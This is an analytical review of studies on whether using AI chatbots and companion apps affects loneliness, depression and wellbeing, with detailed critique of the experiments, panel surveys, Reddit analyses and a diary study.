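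The lack of an effect on mood is some evidence that participants weren't simply trying to please the researchers, since they might then have reported feeling better in every way. This evidence is weaker if they expected a break from AI to help their social lives in particular. The French trial has the same weakness. In both, a belief that AI makes people lonely would bias the result in the same direction, so the two experiments support each other less than trials with unrelated weaknesses would. Researchers could check for this by asking people before assignment how they expect AI to affect them, then looking at the results for those who expect no effect.

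The American groups also earned different bonuses for complying, $80 in the 14-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group. The $80 bonus gave people a reason to hide lapses. The researchers could detect messages on ChatGPT and block other services in the browser, but relied on self-reports for other assistants on a phone. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group had fully complied. Undetected use would probably make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a complete break.

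The bonus may also explain why only 14% of the 14-day group missed the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, whose task was much easier. If the people who left the one-day group were contented and busy, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and the break would look more beneficial than it was. If the loneliest people left, the break would look less beneficial than it was.

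Fréget and colleagues planned to check how unequal dropout could affect their own trial's results, using a method called Lee bounds. The researcher removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have lost the same share, taking out the highest scores in one calculation and the lowest in another. The two results are the most extreme effects that unequal dropout could conceal. In the American experiment, this would mean removing about 13.5% of those who remained in the 14-day group. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.73 between surveys, the removal would shift the adjusted group average up or down by about 0.17 SD. An apparent effect of −0.10 SD could then be anything from −0.27 to +0.07 SD, before allowing for chance.

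Dropout is unlikely to have been so uneven. Zhao and colleagues also gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had left, and found similar effects. The weighting corrects for measured differences, such as age or starting loneliness, but not for people leaving because of how they felt during the study.

### A changed analysis and a narrow group of users

The team had planned to compare the final survey with the starting scores, as the French researchers did, but based their main result on a model that combines all the surveys from the study period. They disclosed the change, and the planned method gave estimates of similar size and direction.

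An estimate of similar size can still be much less certain. At the follow-up, where the researchers did use the simpler kind of model, the standard error for loneliness was about 0.07 SD. If the planned analysis of the final survey was about as precise, an effect of −0.10 SD would have a p-value of around 0.15. The team had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD, three times the size of the one they found. Combining the surveys was a sensible way to increase precision, but a result that reaches p = 0.03 after a change of method needs replication.

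Recruitment limits who the results apply to. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and took only those who would give up AI for $40 a week. People who rely on a chatbot for comfort would probably be among the least willing to accept. A break might restore more human contact for them than it did for participants, or it might mainly cause distress. The experiment therefore provides its weakest evidence about emotional dependence, which is one of the main reasons for proposing limits on use.

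### Account length, daily use and vulnerability

Zhao and colleagues found that the break's effect on loneliness depended on how long participants had had a ChatGPT account (interaction −0.109, p = 0.02), but not on how much time they spent with AI each day before the break (0.002, p = 0.97). If the coefficients are in SD units, someone who had had an account for one SD longer than average would become about 0.21 SD less lonely during the break, while someone one SD below average would see almost no change.

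The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. But early adopters may differ from later ones in age, occupation or how many people they could turn to, and any of these might explain the result. The null result for daily use is also less definite than it looks from its p-value. If it was as precise as the result for account length, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.09. That overlaps with the interval for account length, so it is too early to conclude that years of use matter but daily hours don't.

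The paper's main text does not report testing whether people who were lonely or depressed at the start benefited more from the break. The team measured loneliness beforehand, so it could test this for loneliness. However, the test would reliably detect a difference in effect between the lonelier half and the rest only if that difference were at least about 0.25 SD, which is two and a half times the average effect.

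### What adding AI and removing AI can each show

The French trial compared people's usual AI use with the same use plus a daily personal conversation. It included people with no experience of AI, so it can show what happens when someone takes up the habit, but not the effects of keeping it up for years. The American experiment studied established users but removed all their AI use at once, so it cannot separate the effects of work, searches and personal conversations.

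Removing AI for two weeks also doesn't reverse the effects of earlier use. Someone who lost touch with friends over two years of heavy use will not necessarily get them back in two weeks, so a short break could understate the harm. It could also overstate the harm, because a break is new and people may make a special effort that they would not keep up for a year. Neither experiment assigned several amounts of use, so neither can identify a safe number of minutes a day.

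Whether an experiment adds or removes AI use is particularly important for lonely people. Suppose each day with a personal chatbot conversation adds 0.01 SD of loneliness for everyone, and that lonely people normally have such conversations on eight days a month and others on two. If a trial asked everyone to talk daily and both groups managed 20 days in a month, loneliness would rise by 0.12 SD among lonely people and 0.18 SD among the others. If another trial blocked AI for a month, loneliness would fall by 0.08 SD among lonely people and 0.02 SD among the others.

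| Group | Days before | Effect of adding AI (SD) | Effect of removing AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less lonely | 2 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Lonelier | 8 | +0.12 | −0.08 |

Lonely people seem less vulnerable than others in the trial that adds AI, because they were already having some of the conversations, and more vulnerable in the trial that removes it, because they had more use to give up. In both trials the assignment really does affect the groups differently, but only because they used chatbots different amounts beforehand. The French researchers asked about emotional uses of AI before and after the 28 days, so they could check how much use each group added.

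## Whether lonely and depressed people use chatbots more, or become lonelier by using them

When people choose how much to use chatbots, loneliness and use may be linked because lonely people turn to chatbots or because chatbots make people lonelier. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate these explanations in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) by surveying the same adults four times in 12 months. They report evidence for both, but chatbot use predicted later loneliness on only one of their two measures.

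*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 2,149 people, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey. They also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same four months, and a broader set of questions about social connection.

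### How a cross-lagged panel separates the two directions

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly. A cross-lagged model of a panel uses the scores from one survey to predict the scores in the next, with two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness

The coefficients a and c measure how stable loneliness and use are, and b and d are the cross-lagged paths. The coefficient b is positive if, among people who are equally lonely in January, those who use chatbots more tend to be lonelier in May. This is the pattern to expect if use causes loneliness. The coefficient d is positive if, among people who use chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones tend to use them more in May, which is the selection effect.

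A single survey can show that lonely people often use chatbots, but not whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness. A cross-lagged model, which uses repeated surveys to test whether each predicts later changes in the other, can distinguish the two, but it can't rule out other causes the way an experiment can. For example, someone who loses a job in February may have started using a chatbot in January because the job was already going badly. The loneliness caused by the job loss would then look like an effect of the chatbot.

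### A year of social chatbot use in four countries

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that increased use in turn predicted more isolation. People who felt less socially connected, a broader measure, also went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a later fall in social connection. The researchers caution against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory.

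The result for isolation counts against the explanation that lonely people seek out chatbots but are not affected by using them. Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moving home, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that a breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link between isolation and chatbot use. Smaller or slower changes, such as a friendship fading, could still explain it.

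Dropout adds some uncertainty. Only 979 people, or 46%, completed all four surveys, and another 466 completed three.

Loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other and still form only a very weak vicious circle. If each effect were 0.10 SD per SD over four months, being 1 SD lonelier than average would lead someone to use chatbots 0.10 SD more after four months. That extra use would add 0.01 SD of loneliness after another four, a hundredth of the original difference.

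### Why the two measures gave different answers

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation change more easily than people's settled view of their social lives. A few months of chatbot use might make someone feel more cut off without changing whether they see themselves as a person with friends. This is plausible and fits Maher and colleagues' distinction between the feeling of loneliness and judgments about one's social network. But finding that one path was statistically significant and the other was not does not establish that the two paths differ.

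A difference in stability can also produce this pattern when chatbots have no effect at all. Suppose shy people are always somewhat lonelier than others and always use chatbots somewhat more, so that use and loneliness correlate at 0.2 both within a survey and from one survey to the next. Neither affects the other. The equation for later loneliness then gives

b = r(1 − s) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation of 0.2 and s is the correlation between loneliness scores in successive surveys. If s is 0.5, b comes out at 0.10. If s is 0.8, b is only 0.04. The path appears because one loneliness score is an imperfect measure of how lonely a person usually is, and chatbot use supplies some of the missing information. The less stable the loneliness measure, the more it supplies.

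Folk and Dunn describe their broader measure as more stable, so both explanations predict a larger path coefficient for the single question. Researchers can reduce the problem with a random-intercept model, which requires at least three surveys. It estimates each person's usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness, then tests whether people who use chatbots more than usual are later lonelier than usual.

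Experiments avoid the problem of lasting differences between people. The French trial, in which people assigned to have a daily personal conversation with AI became lonelier, is therefore better evidence than any panel study that use can come before an increase in loneliness. The panel study is some evidence that something similar happens when people choose to use AI.

Neither path tests whether chatbots affect lonely people more than others. To test that, researchers would add an interaction between earlier loneliness and earlier use to the first equation. The Association for Psychological Science says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, a question Dunn calls urgent.

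### Daily AI use and depression in 20,847 American adults

A much larger survey, reported in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), questioned 20,847 people once, in April and May 2025. About one in ten used AI at least daily. Their odds of scoring 10 or more on the PHQ-9, the usual threshold for moderate depression, were about 30% higher than other people's (odds ratio 1.29, 95% CI 1.15 to 1.46), after adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area.

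Among people who used AI less than daily, 25.9% reached the threshold. Raising their odds by 29% would bring that share to about 31%, which is an increase in risk of about five percentage points, or 20% in relative terms.

The same figures also show that people who scored 10 or more were more likely to use AI daily (12.5%, compared with just under 10% of those who scored lower). Perlis and colleagues state that their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, or neither, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

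Among daily users, more frequent use was not associated with more depression. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points (0.16 SD) higher on the PHQ-9, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points (0.13 SD) higher. If AI caused depression in proportion to use, the heavier users should have had the larger difference, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest increase with use.

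Age made a difference to the association, and the interaction between age and AI use was significant.

| Age | Daily users in the survey | Odds ratio for moderate or worse depression |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 214 | Not significant |
| 25–44 | 1,159 | 1.32 |
| 45–64 | 624 | 1.54 |
| 65 and over | 155 | Not significant |

The association was strongest at ages 45 to 64, although it is described in the paper's abstract as particularly strong among younger users. The lack of a significant result among the youngest adults is weak evidence of safety, because that group included 214 daily users. The margin of error on their average PHQ-9 score would be at least a point either way, nearly as large as the differences found in the middle age groups. The survey included nobody under 18.

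Personal use was associated with depression (0.31 points, 0.10 to 0.52), but use for work or school was not. However, 87% of daily users used AI for something personal, which could mean planning a holiday or talking about a divorce, so the survey cannot show whether emotional conversations account for the difference.

The study largely rules out the explanation that depressed people just spend more time online. How often people used AI did not correlate with how often they used social media, and adding social media use to the analysis did not change the result. The study cannot rule out that an existing psychiatric condition leads to both depression and AI use.

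### Depressed adolescents and later dependence on AI

The main panel study of adolescents points to selection, meaning that those already in distress use chatbots more. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, averaging 13 years old, in the spring and autumn of 2022. It measured AI dependence with five statements adapted from smartphone addiction scales, such as having tried and failed to cut down. The share of students above its cutoff for dependence rose from 17% to 24%.

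| Earlier score | Later score | Path | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 | < 0.001 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 | < 0.001 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 | 0.19 |

Huang and colleagues count a path between 0.07 and 0.12 as medium-sized for this kind of model. A path of this size means that a student whose depression score was 1 SD higher than a classmate's in spring scored about a tenth of an SD higher on AI dependence in autumn, if the two were equally dependent on AI in spring.

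The null result is unusually precise. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.045 for the path from dependence to depression, which rules out all but a small average worsening over those months. Lasting differences between students, such as shyness, would tend to push this estimate above zero, so a result close to zero is harder to dismiss.

The evidence that depression leads to dependence is weaker, because the same lasting differences between people could explain much of the link. The questionnaires also overlap, since one of the dependence statements is about feeling anxious and upset without AI. An anxious student may be more likely to agree with that statement regardless of how they use AI.

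The bigger limitation is that these students would have been thinking mostly of older chatbots and voice assistants such as Siri. The published questionnaire gives ChatGPT as an example, but ChatGPT came out only in late 2022. Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now. That was a fair reading of their data, but they had little data on chatbots that can hold a long conversation about a student's problems.

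In *AI Empowerment or Hidden Concern?*, Hou, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed 221 university students for six months and found a similar pattern. Anxiety predicted later use of AI for escape and for social contact, and depression predicted later use for escape, but no motive for using AI predicted later mental health. With so few students, the analysis could easily have missed a path coefficient of 0.10, and these results concern motives for using AI rather than the amount of use.

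Nagata and colleagues conclude in their review that symptoms predict AI use more consistently than AI use predicts symptoms. The longitudinal evidence they cite for adolescents is the panel by Huang and colleagues, so the review's conclusion should not count as support separate from that panel. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found no direct link between adults' earlier use of the companion app Character.AI and their well-being about a year later, though sustained use was associated with lower well-being.

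Scales of "dependence" do not all measure the same thing, which may explain some odd results. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, a three-wave study, found that more dependent students were less likely to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and that this lower avoidance was linked to less anxiety. Its dependence scale covered insecurity without AI and a need for reassurance from it. A student who checks every essay with a chatbot could score high while still facing the work, so the researchers do not take the result as proof that dependence protects anyone.

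### Support from AI and support from people

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, measured the support students felt they got from chatbots rather than how much they used them. Hu surveyed the same 1,200 Chinese students three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. All had recently used a chatbot such as DeepSeek, Doubao or ChatGPT, and they rated how often they felt cared for, informed or helped when using it.

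| Path | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI support, then loneliness | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |
| AI support, then social anxiety | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Social anxiety, then loneliness | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Students who felt more supported by AI were later less lonely, at least in the second half of the semester, but also more anxious about meeting and talking to people. Socially anxious students tended to become lonelier, so AI support was also indirectly linked to greater loneliness. This indirect link was 0.038 (95% CI 0.026 to 0.050), about a quarter of the size of the link between AI support and lower loneliness.

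Hu also tested whether support from family and friends changed these links. This is one of the few panel studies to have tested a moderator. Feeling more supported by AI predicted less loneliness among students with strong human support (1 SD above average; slope −0.29), but not among those with weak human support (1 SD below; slope −0.02, not significant). The interaction for social anxiety was also significant, implying slopes of roughly 0.24 for students with weak human support and 0.08 for those with strong support.

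If the links are causal, chatbot use raised anxiety more among students with the least help from other people, and gave them none of the relief that other students got. This would contradict the hope that chatbots help people who have nobody else the most. One possible reason is that a chatbot can help students work out what to say to their friends, which is no use to students who have none. Hu did not measure what students did after their conversations, or whether they saw less of other people.

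There are several reasons to doubt that the links are causal:

- The random-intercept model did not produce a stable solution, so Hu had to rely on the ordinary cross-lagged model. The results could reflect lasting differences between students.
- The path from AI support to loneliness in the second half of the semester was −0.09 with few adjustments and −0.17 with all of them, so its size depends heavily on the choice of model.
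- Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of who was in which class. Classmates tend to resemble each other, and ignoring this probably makes the results look more certain than they are.
- The depression figures fit together poorly. The average PHQ-9 score hardly changed between the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread), but the reported share of students scoring 10 or more rose from 55% to 73%.

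Students in the panel who felt supported by AI were later more anxious, and differences in their anxiety, depression or loneliness scores at the previous survey do not fully explain this. A lasting tendency to find people difficult and chatbots comforting could still explain it, because scores from one survey would capture that tendency only in part.

*AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) surveyed 395 Chinese chatbot users and found that socially anxious people depended more on chatbots. This link was somewhat weaker among those with more support from other people. The survey was done only once, so friends may protect anxious people from dependence, or people who depend on chatbots may lose touch with friends.

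### Purpose and amount of use

Several of these studies suggest that people's mental health is more closely related to why they use AI than to how often they use it. The clearest example is *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students. It found no association between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms (−0.016). Using AI to search for information (−0.089) or to translate (−0.058) was associated with fewer symptoms, while using it for chatting or companionship was associated with slightly more (0.039).

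Using chatbots for help with writing (0.060) or programming (0.057) was more strongly associated with depression than using them for companionship, so the findings don't neatly separate harmless study use from harmful emotional use. Students who are struggling with their courses may both feel low and need more help with assignments. All the associations were small, and adding the eight purposes to the analysis raised the share of variation in symptoms it explained from 3.8% to 5.9%.

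In one study that Nagata and colleagues reviewed, young adults who used AI for social and emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it for learning and exploration were less depressed, anxious and lonely. Seeking support was linked to loneliness among young men but not young women.

Selection would also produce a link between unhappiness and why people use chatbots, because unhappy people have more reason to look for comfort. Huang and colleagues found some evidence of this. Depressed adolescents later became more inclined to use AI for escape and social contact, and less inclined to use it for entertainment or information. Of these four motives, only escape and social contact predicted later dependence. But the path from depression to dependence through either motive was tiny, at 0.005 for social contact and 0.008 for escape.

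Experiments that assigned people a purpose for using a chatbot have found little effect. The four-week ChatGPT trial found no clear effect of personal topics on loneliness, and the British trial of warm and reserved chatbots found only a small effect of emotional topics on emotional health. Practical use may also contribute to loneliness, since most participants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* used AI mainly for productivity and still became slightly less lonely when they gave it up. Asking people why they use chatbots may help a doctor or a company notice who is already unhappy, but there is little evidence that steering someone from emotional to practical topics would make them less lonely.

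## Companion-app users with few friends

People with few friends might gain the most from a companion app, or have the least to fall back on if it harms them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to user-created characters. In the first version of their paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), they reported that using chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being most strongly among people with little support from others. In the revised version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, they found no such difference between people with little support and those with more.

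### How the survey measured companionship and friends

Participants had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. When asked for their main purpose, 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51.1% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their favorite chatbot in their own words. A smaller group of 237 also donated their chat histories, which language models sorted by purpose.

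The researchers measured intensity with seven questions, including how long people chatted each day, how proud they were of using chatbots and how sorry they would be to lose them, so a high score can reflect enthusiasm as well as long hours. They measured self-disclosure by asking how comfortable people felt sharing personal matters with a chatbot. The well-being score was the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to six questions about life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

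Participants answered two questions on offline network size, reporting how many relatives and how many friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. Total scores ranged from 2 to 12 and averaged 5.73 (SD 1.98), which probably corresponds to about two relatives and two friends.

### Companionship, intensity and network size

People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons (95% CI 0.25 to 0.70). That is a little over a third of a standard deviation. The gap was only 0.22 to 0.28 points in models that did not control for intensity of use.

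The table shows whether the gap depended on other characteristics. A negative number means that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who scored higher on that characteristic.

| Interaction with companionship | Companionship as main purpose | Companionship in own description |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.31 (p = 0.014) | 0.01 (p = 0.93) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.38 (p = 0.002) | −0.11 (p = 0.19) |
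| Network size | 0.07 (p = 0.51) | 0.01 (p = 0.84) |

Well-being was 0.30 points higher for each SD of intensity among people with other main purposes, but almost flat (−0.01) among companionship users. The gap between the two groups therefore widened with intensity because the other users reported higher well-being, while intense companionship users were no worse off than light ones. The pattern for self-disclosure is more worrying, since well-being among companionship users was 0.30 points lower for each SD of disclosure. However, only about 133 people gave companionship as their main purpose, and neither interaction was significant with the broader measure.

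The companionship gap did not clearly vary with network size. The interaction estimate of 0.07 (confidence interval −0.14 to 0.28) implies a gap of 0.29 points among people with networks 1 SD smaller than average and 0.15 points among those with networks 1 SD larger. At the upper end of the interval, the gaps would be about 0.50 points and zero. The measure based on people's own descriptions gives a narrower interval, from −0.12 to 0.15.

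Zhang and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is reliably smaller than a chosen limit, and concluded that there was no meaningful interaction. Their limit was 0.10, apparently with both companionship and well-being measured in SDs, since the test result matches their other figures only in those units. Because so few people chose companionship, this limit allows the well-being gap between those who did and those who didn't to change by about 0.4 points for each SD of network size. The study therefore gives little reason to think that companionship use is worse for people with few friends, but a moderate difference remains possible.

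Network size did interact with intensity (−0.11, 95% CI −0.18 to −0.05). The next table shows this model's predicted well-being, in points relative to someone with average use and an average network. "Low" and "high" mean 1 SD below and above the average.

| Network size | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| High | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Intense chatbot users had higher well-being than light users, by 0.72 points among people with small social networks and 0.28 points among people with large ones. This could mean that chatbots partly make up for missing friends. The researchers prefer the explanation that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefit of having friends, because the advantage of a large network shrinks from 1.24 points among light users to 0.80 among intense users. Both explanations fit the same interaction, so the survey can't show which is right. People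 with few friends who feel well may also be more enthusiastic about their hobbies, including chatbots.

Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), states that intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor well-being. However, the interaction between intensity of use and network size was in the opposite direction. Intense users with few friends reported lower well-being than intense users with many, but light users with few friends reported the lowest of all. The summary also quotes Diyi Yang, a senior member of the team, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a one-time survey cannot establish this.

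People with smaller social networks were more willing to confide in chatbots. The study does not report whether confiding was more strongly associated with lower well-being in this group.

### Why having few friends is not the same as being lonely

The network questions do not measure whether people want more friends than they have. Someone content with two close friends may be less lonely than a recently divorced person with nine confidants. The questions also count only people to confide in, not people to have dinner with, for example.

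Suppose loneliness moderates the effect of companionship use, making it 0.10 SD worse for each SD of loneliness. If the correlation between network size and loneliness is −0.4, an analysis that uses network size instead would find a change of only 0.04 SD. A study large enough to detect a change of 0.10 SD could easily miss one that small, which could explain the null result.

The survey could not easily have tested loneliness as a moderator, because "I feel lonely" was one of the six items in the well-being score. Two other items, on belonging and social support, also concern relationships. That overlap probably explains part of the strong link between network size and well-being, since people with more confidants will agree more often that others support them.

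### The same app a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again after an average of 12 months. Only 439 (37%) completed the second survey, mostly because others had left the recruitment platform. The heaviest users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but it depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

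Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among everyone who returned, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start still tended to do so a year later (0.42 SD per SD). They also tended to use it more for companionship and to be more willing to disclose personal matters, so people who began with other purposes may develop a companion-like habit.

Since earlier use had no direct link with later well-being, the researchers estimated an indirect one through continued use. They multiplied the link between earlier and later intensity by the link between later intensity and later well-being, after adjusting for well-being at the start:

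0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

Someone whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intense at the start would therefore score about 0.03 SD lower a year later through continued use, or roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. The corresponding figure was −0.02 SD for both companionship (in people's own descriptions) and self-disclosure. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the indirect associations were larger, at −0.06 SD for both intensity and self-disclosure.

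### What less time with people can explain

In the second survey, participants also reported how much time they spent with others in person. More intense users spent less time with others (−0.17 SD per SD), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect association between intensity of use and well-being of about −0.02 SD. This indirect association was similar for companionship and self-disclosure.

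Less contact with people explained only about 30% of the association between intensity and lower well-being, so the coefficients don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the main reason. After the researchers accounted for time with others, the association was still −0.06 SD. It was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't mean contact had explained most of the original association.

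A mediation analysis splits an association into parts, assuming that the researchers have put the steps in the right order. Here they measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so the data cannot show which order is right. Someone whose friends moved away might see fewer people, talk to chatbots more and feel worse, and the figures would look much the same. Reversing the first step, so that contact affects chatbot use, leaves its coefficient at roughly −0.17.

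Randomly assigning chatbot use would show whether it changes how much contact people have with others, as in the experiment where people who gave up AI saw others more often. It would still be uncertain whether that change in contact affected well-being. If the researchers had also measured contact at the start, they could have checked whether it fell among people who kept using chatbots.

The study did not test whether these links were stronger among lonely or isolated people. Zhang and colleagues list loneliness, offline support and earlier mental health among the characteristics that future research should examine.

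### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what Replika users had already written on Reddit, a site of public forums. Unlike survey answers, these posts were not written in response to researchers' questions about well-being. They identified 3,451 people who used phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

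For comparison, the researchers collected posts from forums about ChatGPT and similar assistants, voice assistants such as Alexa, and from general forums about films and cute animals. They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often the person posted, which words they used and how much distress they had expressed beforehand. They then grouped people with similar estimates and compared Replika users with the others in each group. Matching left 1,984 Replika users. The largest remaining difference between Replika users and the others on any matched characteristic was 0.23 SD, just below the usual limit of 0.25.

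Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness, depression and similar problems classified people's writing. The table shows how much more each type of expression rose among Replika users than in each comparison group. The figures are percentage points of all posts, or of all words for interpersonal focus.

| Expression | Assistant users | Voice-assistant users | General users |
|---|---|---|---|
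| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Stress | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |
| Interpersonal focus | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The difference in loneliness was about one extra lonely post in 200. The relative differences that Yuan and colleagues report, 63% to 106%, sound much larger because lonely posts were rare. They treat the greater focus on relationships and the changes in how people wrote about grief as possible benefits. In interviews with 18 companion-app users, people described comfort and a place to speak without being judged, but also reliance and withdrawal from others.

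Lonely language rose among Replika users only relative to the three comparison groups, because it fell in those groups and barely changed among Replika users. Matching could have produced some of that fall. If Replika users generally write more about loneliness than people in other forums, their matches will include some people who were having an unusually lonely year. Those people would tend to write less about loneliness afterwards (regression to the mean), which would make Replika users appear to get worse by comparison. A year of posts is less prone to such swings than a single questionnaire, however.

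Another problem is that the subject of people's posts changed. The researchers collected each person's entire Reddit history, so the second year would include posts in the Replika forums and the first would not. People discussing a companion app are likely to mention loneliness and relationships whether or not their own lives have changed. The researchers also used each person's first post in such a forum as the starting date, which could be months after they installed the app.

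### Whether people disclose more because they are getting worse

All three studies found a link between distress and either confiding in chatbots or writing about them. This could be because people whose lives are deteriorating have more to confide. In one post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase, a person who was losing friends asked whether Replika might help. That person's loneliness came before the chatbot, but a count of lonely posts in the forum would still include their post.

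The donated Character.AI conversations also fit this explanation. Emotional distress made up 60.8% of the topics in highly personal conversations and suicidal thoughts made up 18.0%, and people seldom discuss these with a chatbot unless they are already struggling.

The year-long study had data that could have helped test this, but its main models did not include a path from low well-being at the start to greater disclosure later. As a check, the researchers replaced chatbot use at the second survey with various blends of earlier and later use. The association with lower well-being was strongest when the blend relied most on later use. This pattern is consistent with people turning to chatbots when they feel bad, but also with a harmful effect that acts quickly.

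In the first Character.AI survey, people who disclosed more had lower well-being only if they mainly sought companionship. Among other users, those who disclosed more had slightly higher well-being. This difference is harder to explain if disclosure is just a sign of distress, because disclosure should then have been linked to lower well-being in both groups, unless people with other purposes mostly disclosed more cheerful things.

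The trials that assigned personal or emotional topics give better evidence about cause. Their participants were not committed companion-app users, but the effects were small or null, so much of the link between disclosure and low well-being is likely due to people who already felt worse before the conversations. A more direct test would ask companion-app users about their mood several times a day and randomly prompt some of them to discuss something personal, to see whether mood falls before or after the disclosure.

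## A two-week diary study of users grouped by depression, loneliness and anxiety

Many studies of vulnerable users look at one condition at a time. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, divided 766 ChatGPT users by whether they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The higher-scoring group talked to ChatGPT more about loneliness, relationships and mental health, often late at night. But grouping users by depression alone puts someone with severe social anxiety and little depression in the same group as someone with no symptoms.

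A 2026 diary study of role-play companions grouped 102 adults by depression, loneliness and social anxiety together. The researchers concluded that chatting brought short-term relief but could mask a longer-term decline, though their figures support the relief better than the decline.

The researchers recruited people in Australia who already used role-play companions, and built a website offering 500 popular characters. Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week. They picked an emoji to show their mood when they logged in, after five minutes and after ten. They completed the PHQ-8 at the start, on day 7, and on day 14, a week after the conversations ended. Participants may still have used chatbots during the second week, since they had their own companion apps.

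The researchers had first interviewed 16 users. Some said the comfort lasted, and others said it didn't. One felt relieved while chatting but felt bad afterwards on realizing that they would rather talk to the character than to people.

### Four groups from three questionnaires

| Group | People | Depression (PHQ-8) | Loneliness (ULS-8) | Social anxiety (SIAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | Low | Low | Low |
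| Anxiety-dominant | 12 | Low | Moderate | High |
| Mild distress | 10 | Moderate | High | High |
| High on all three | 23 | High | High | High |

The researchers formed these groups with k-means, a method that starts with a chosen number of centers and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, warns that k-means always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, which can give a false impression of success.

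The researchers chose four groups using the elbow method, which involves plotting how much variation remains within the groups as their number grows and choosing the point where the curve bends. Schubert argues that researchers should stop using the method because it has so little theoretical support.

A better check is the silhouette score, which compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. It is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The four groups scored 0.50 on average. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, treat 0.5 as the usual threshold for reliable groups, so the result barely meets it.

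Even a silhouette score of 0.5 can occur without gaps between groups of people. If participants were spread evenly along a line from no distress to severe distress, cutting the line into four equal parts would give a score of about 0.57. Depression, loneliness and anxiety tend to rise together, so at least some of the groups may be sections of a continuum. This explanation fits the anxiety-dominant group less well, because its members had high anxiety without much depression.

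Dalmaijer and colleagues also recommend at least 20 to 30 people for each expected group, but two of this study's four groups had only 10 and 12. With so few people, a slightly different sample could have produced different groups.

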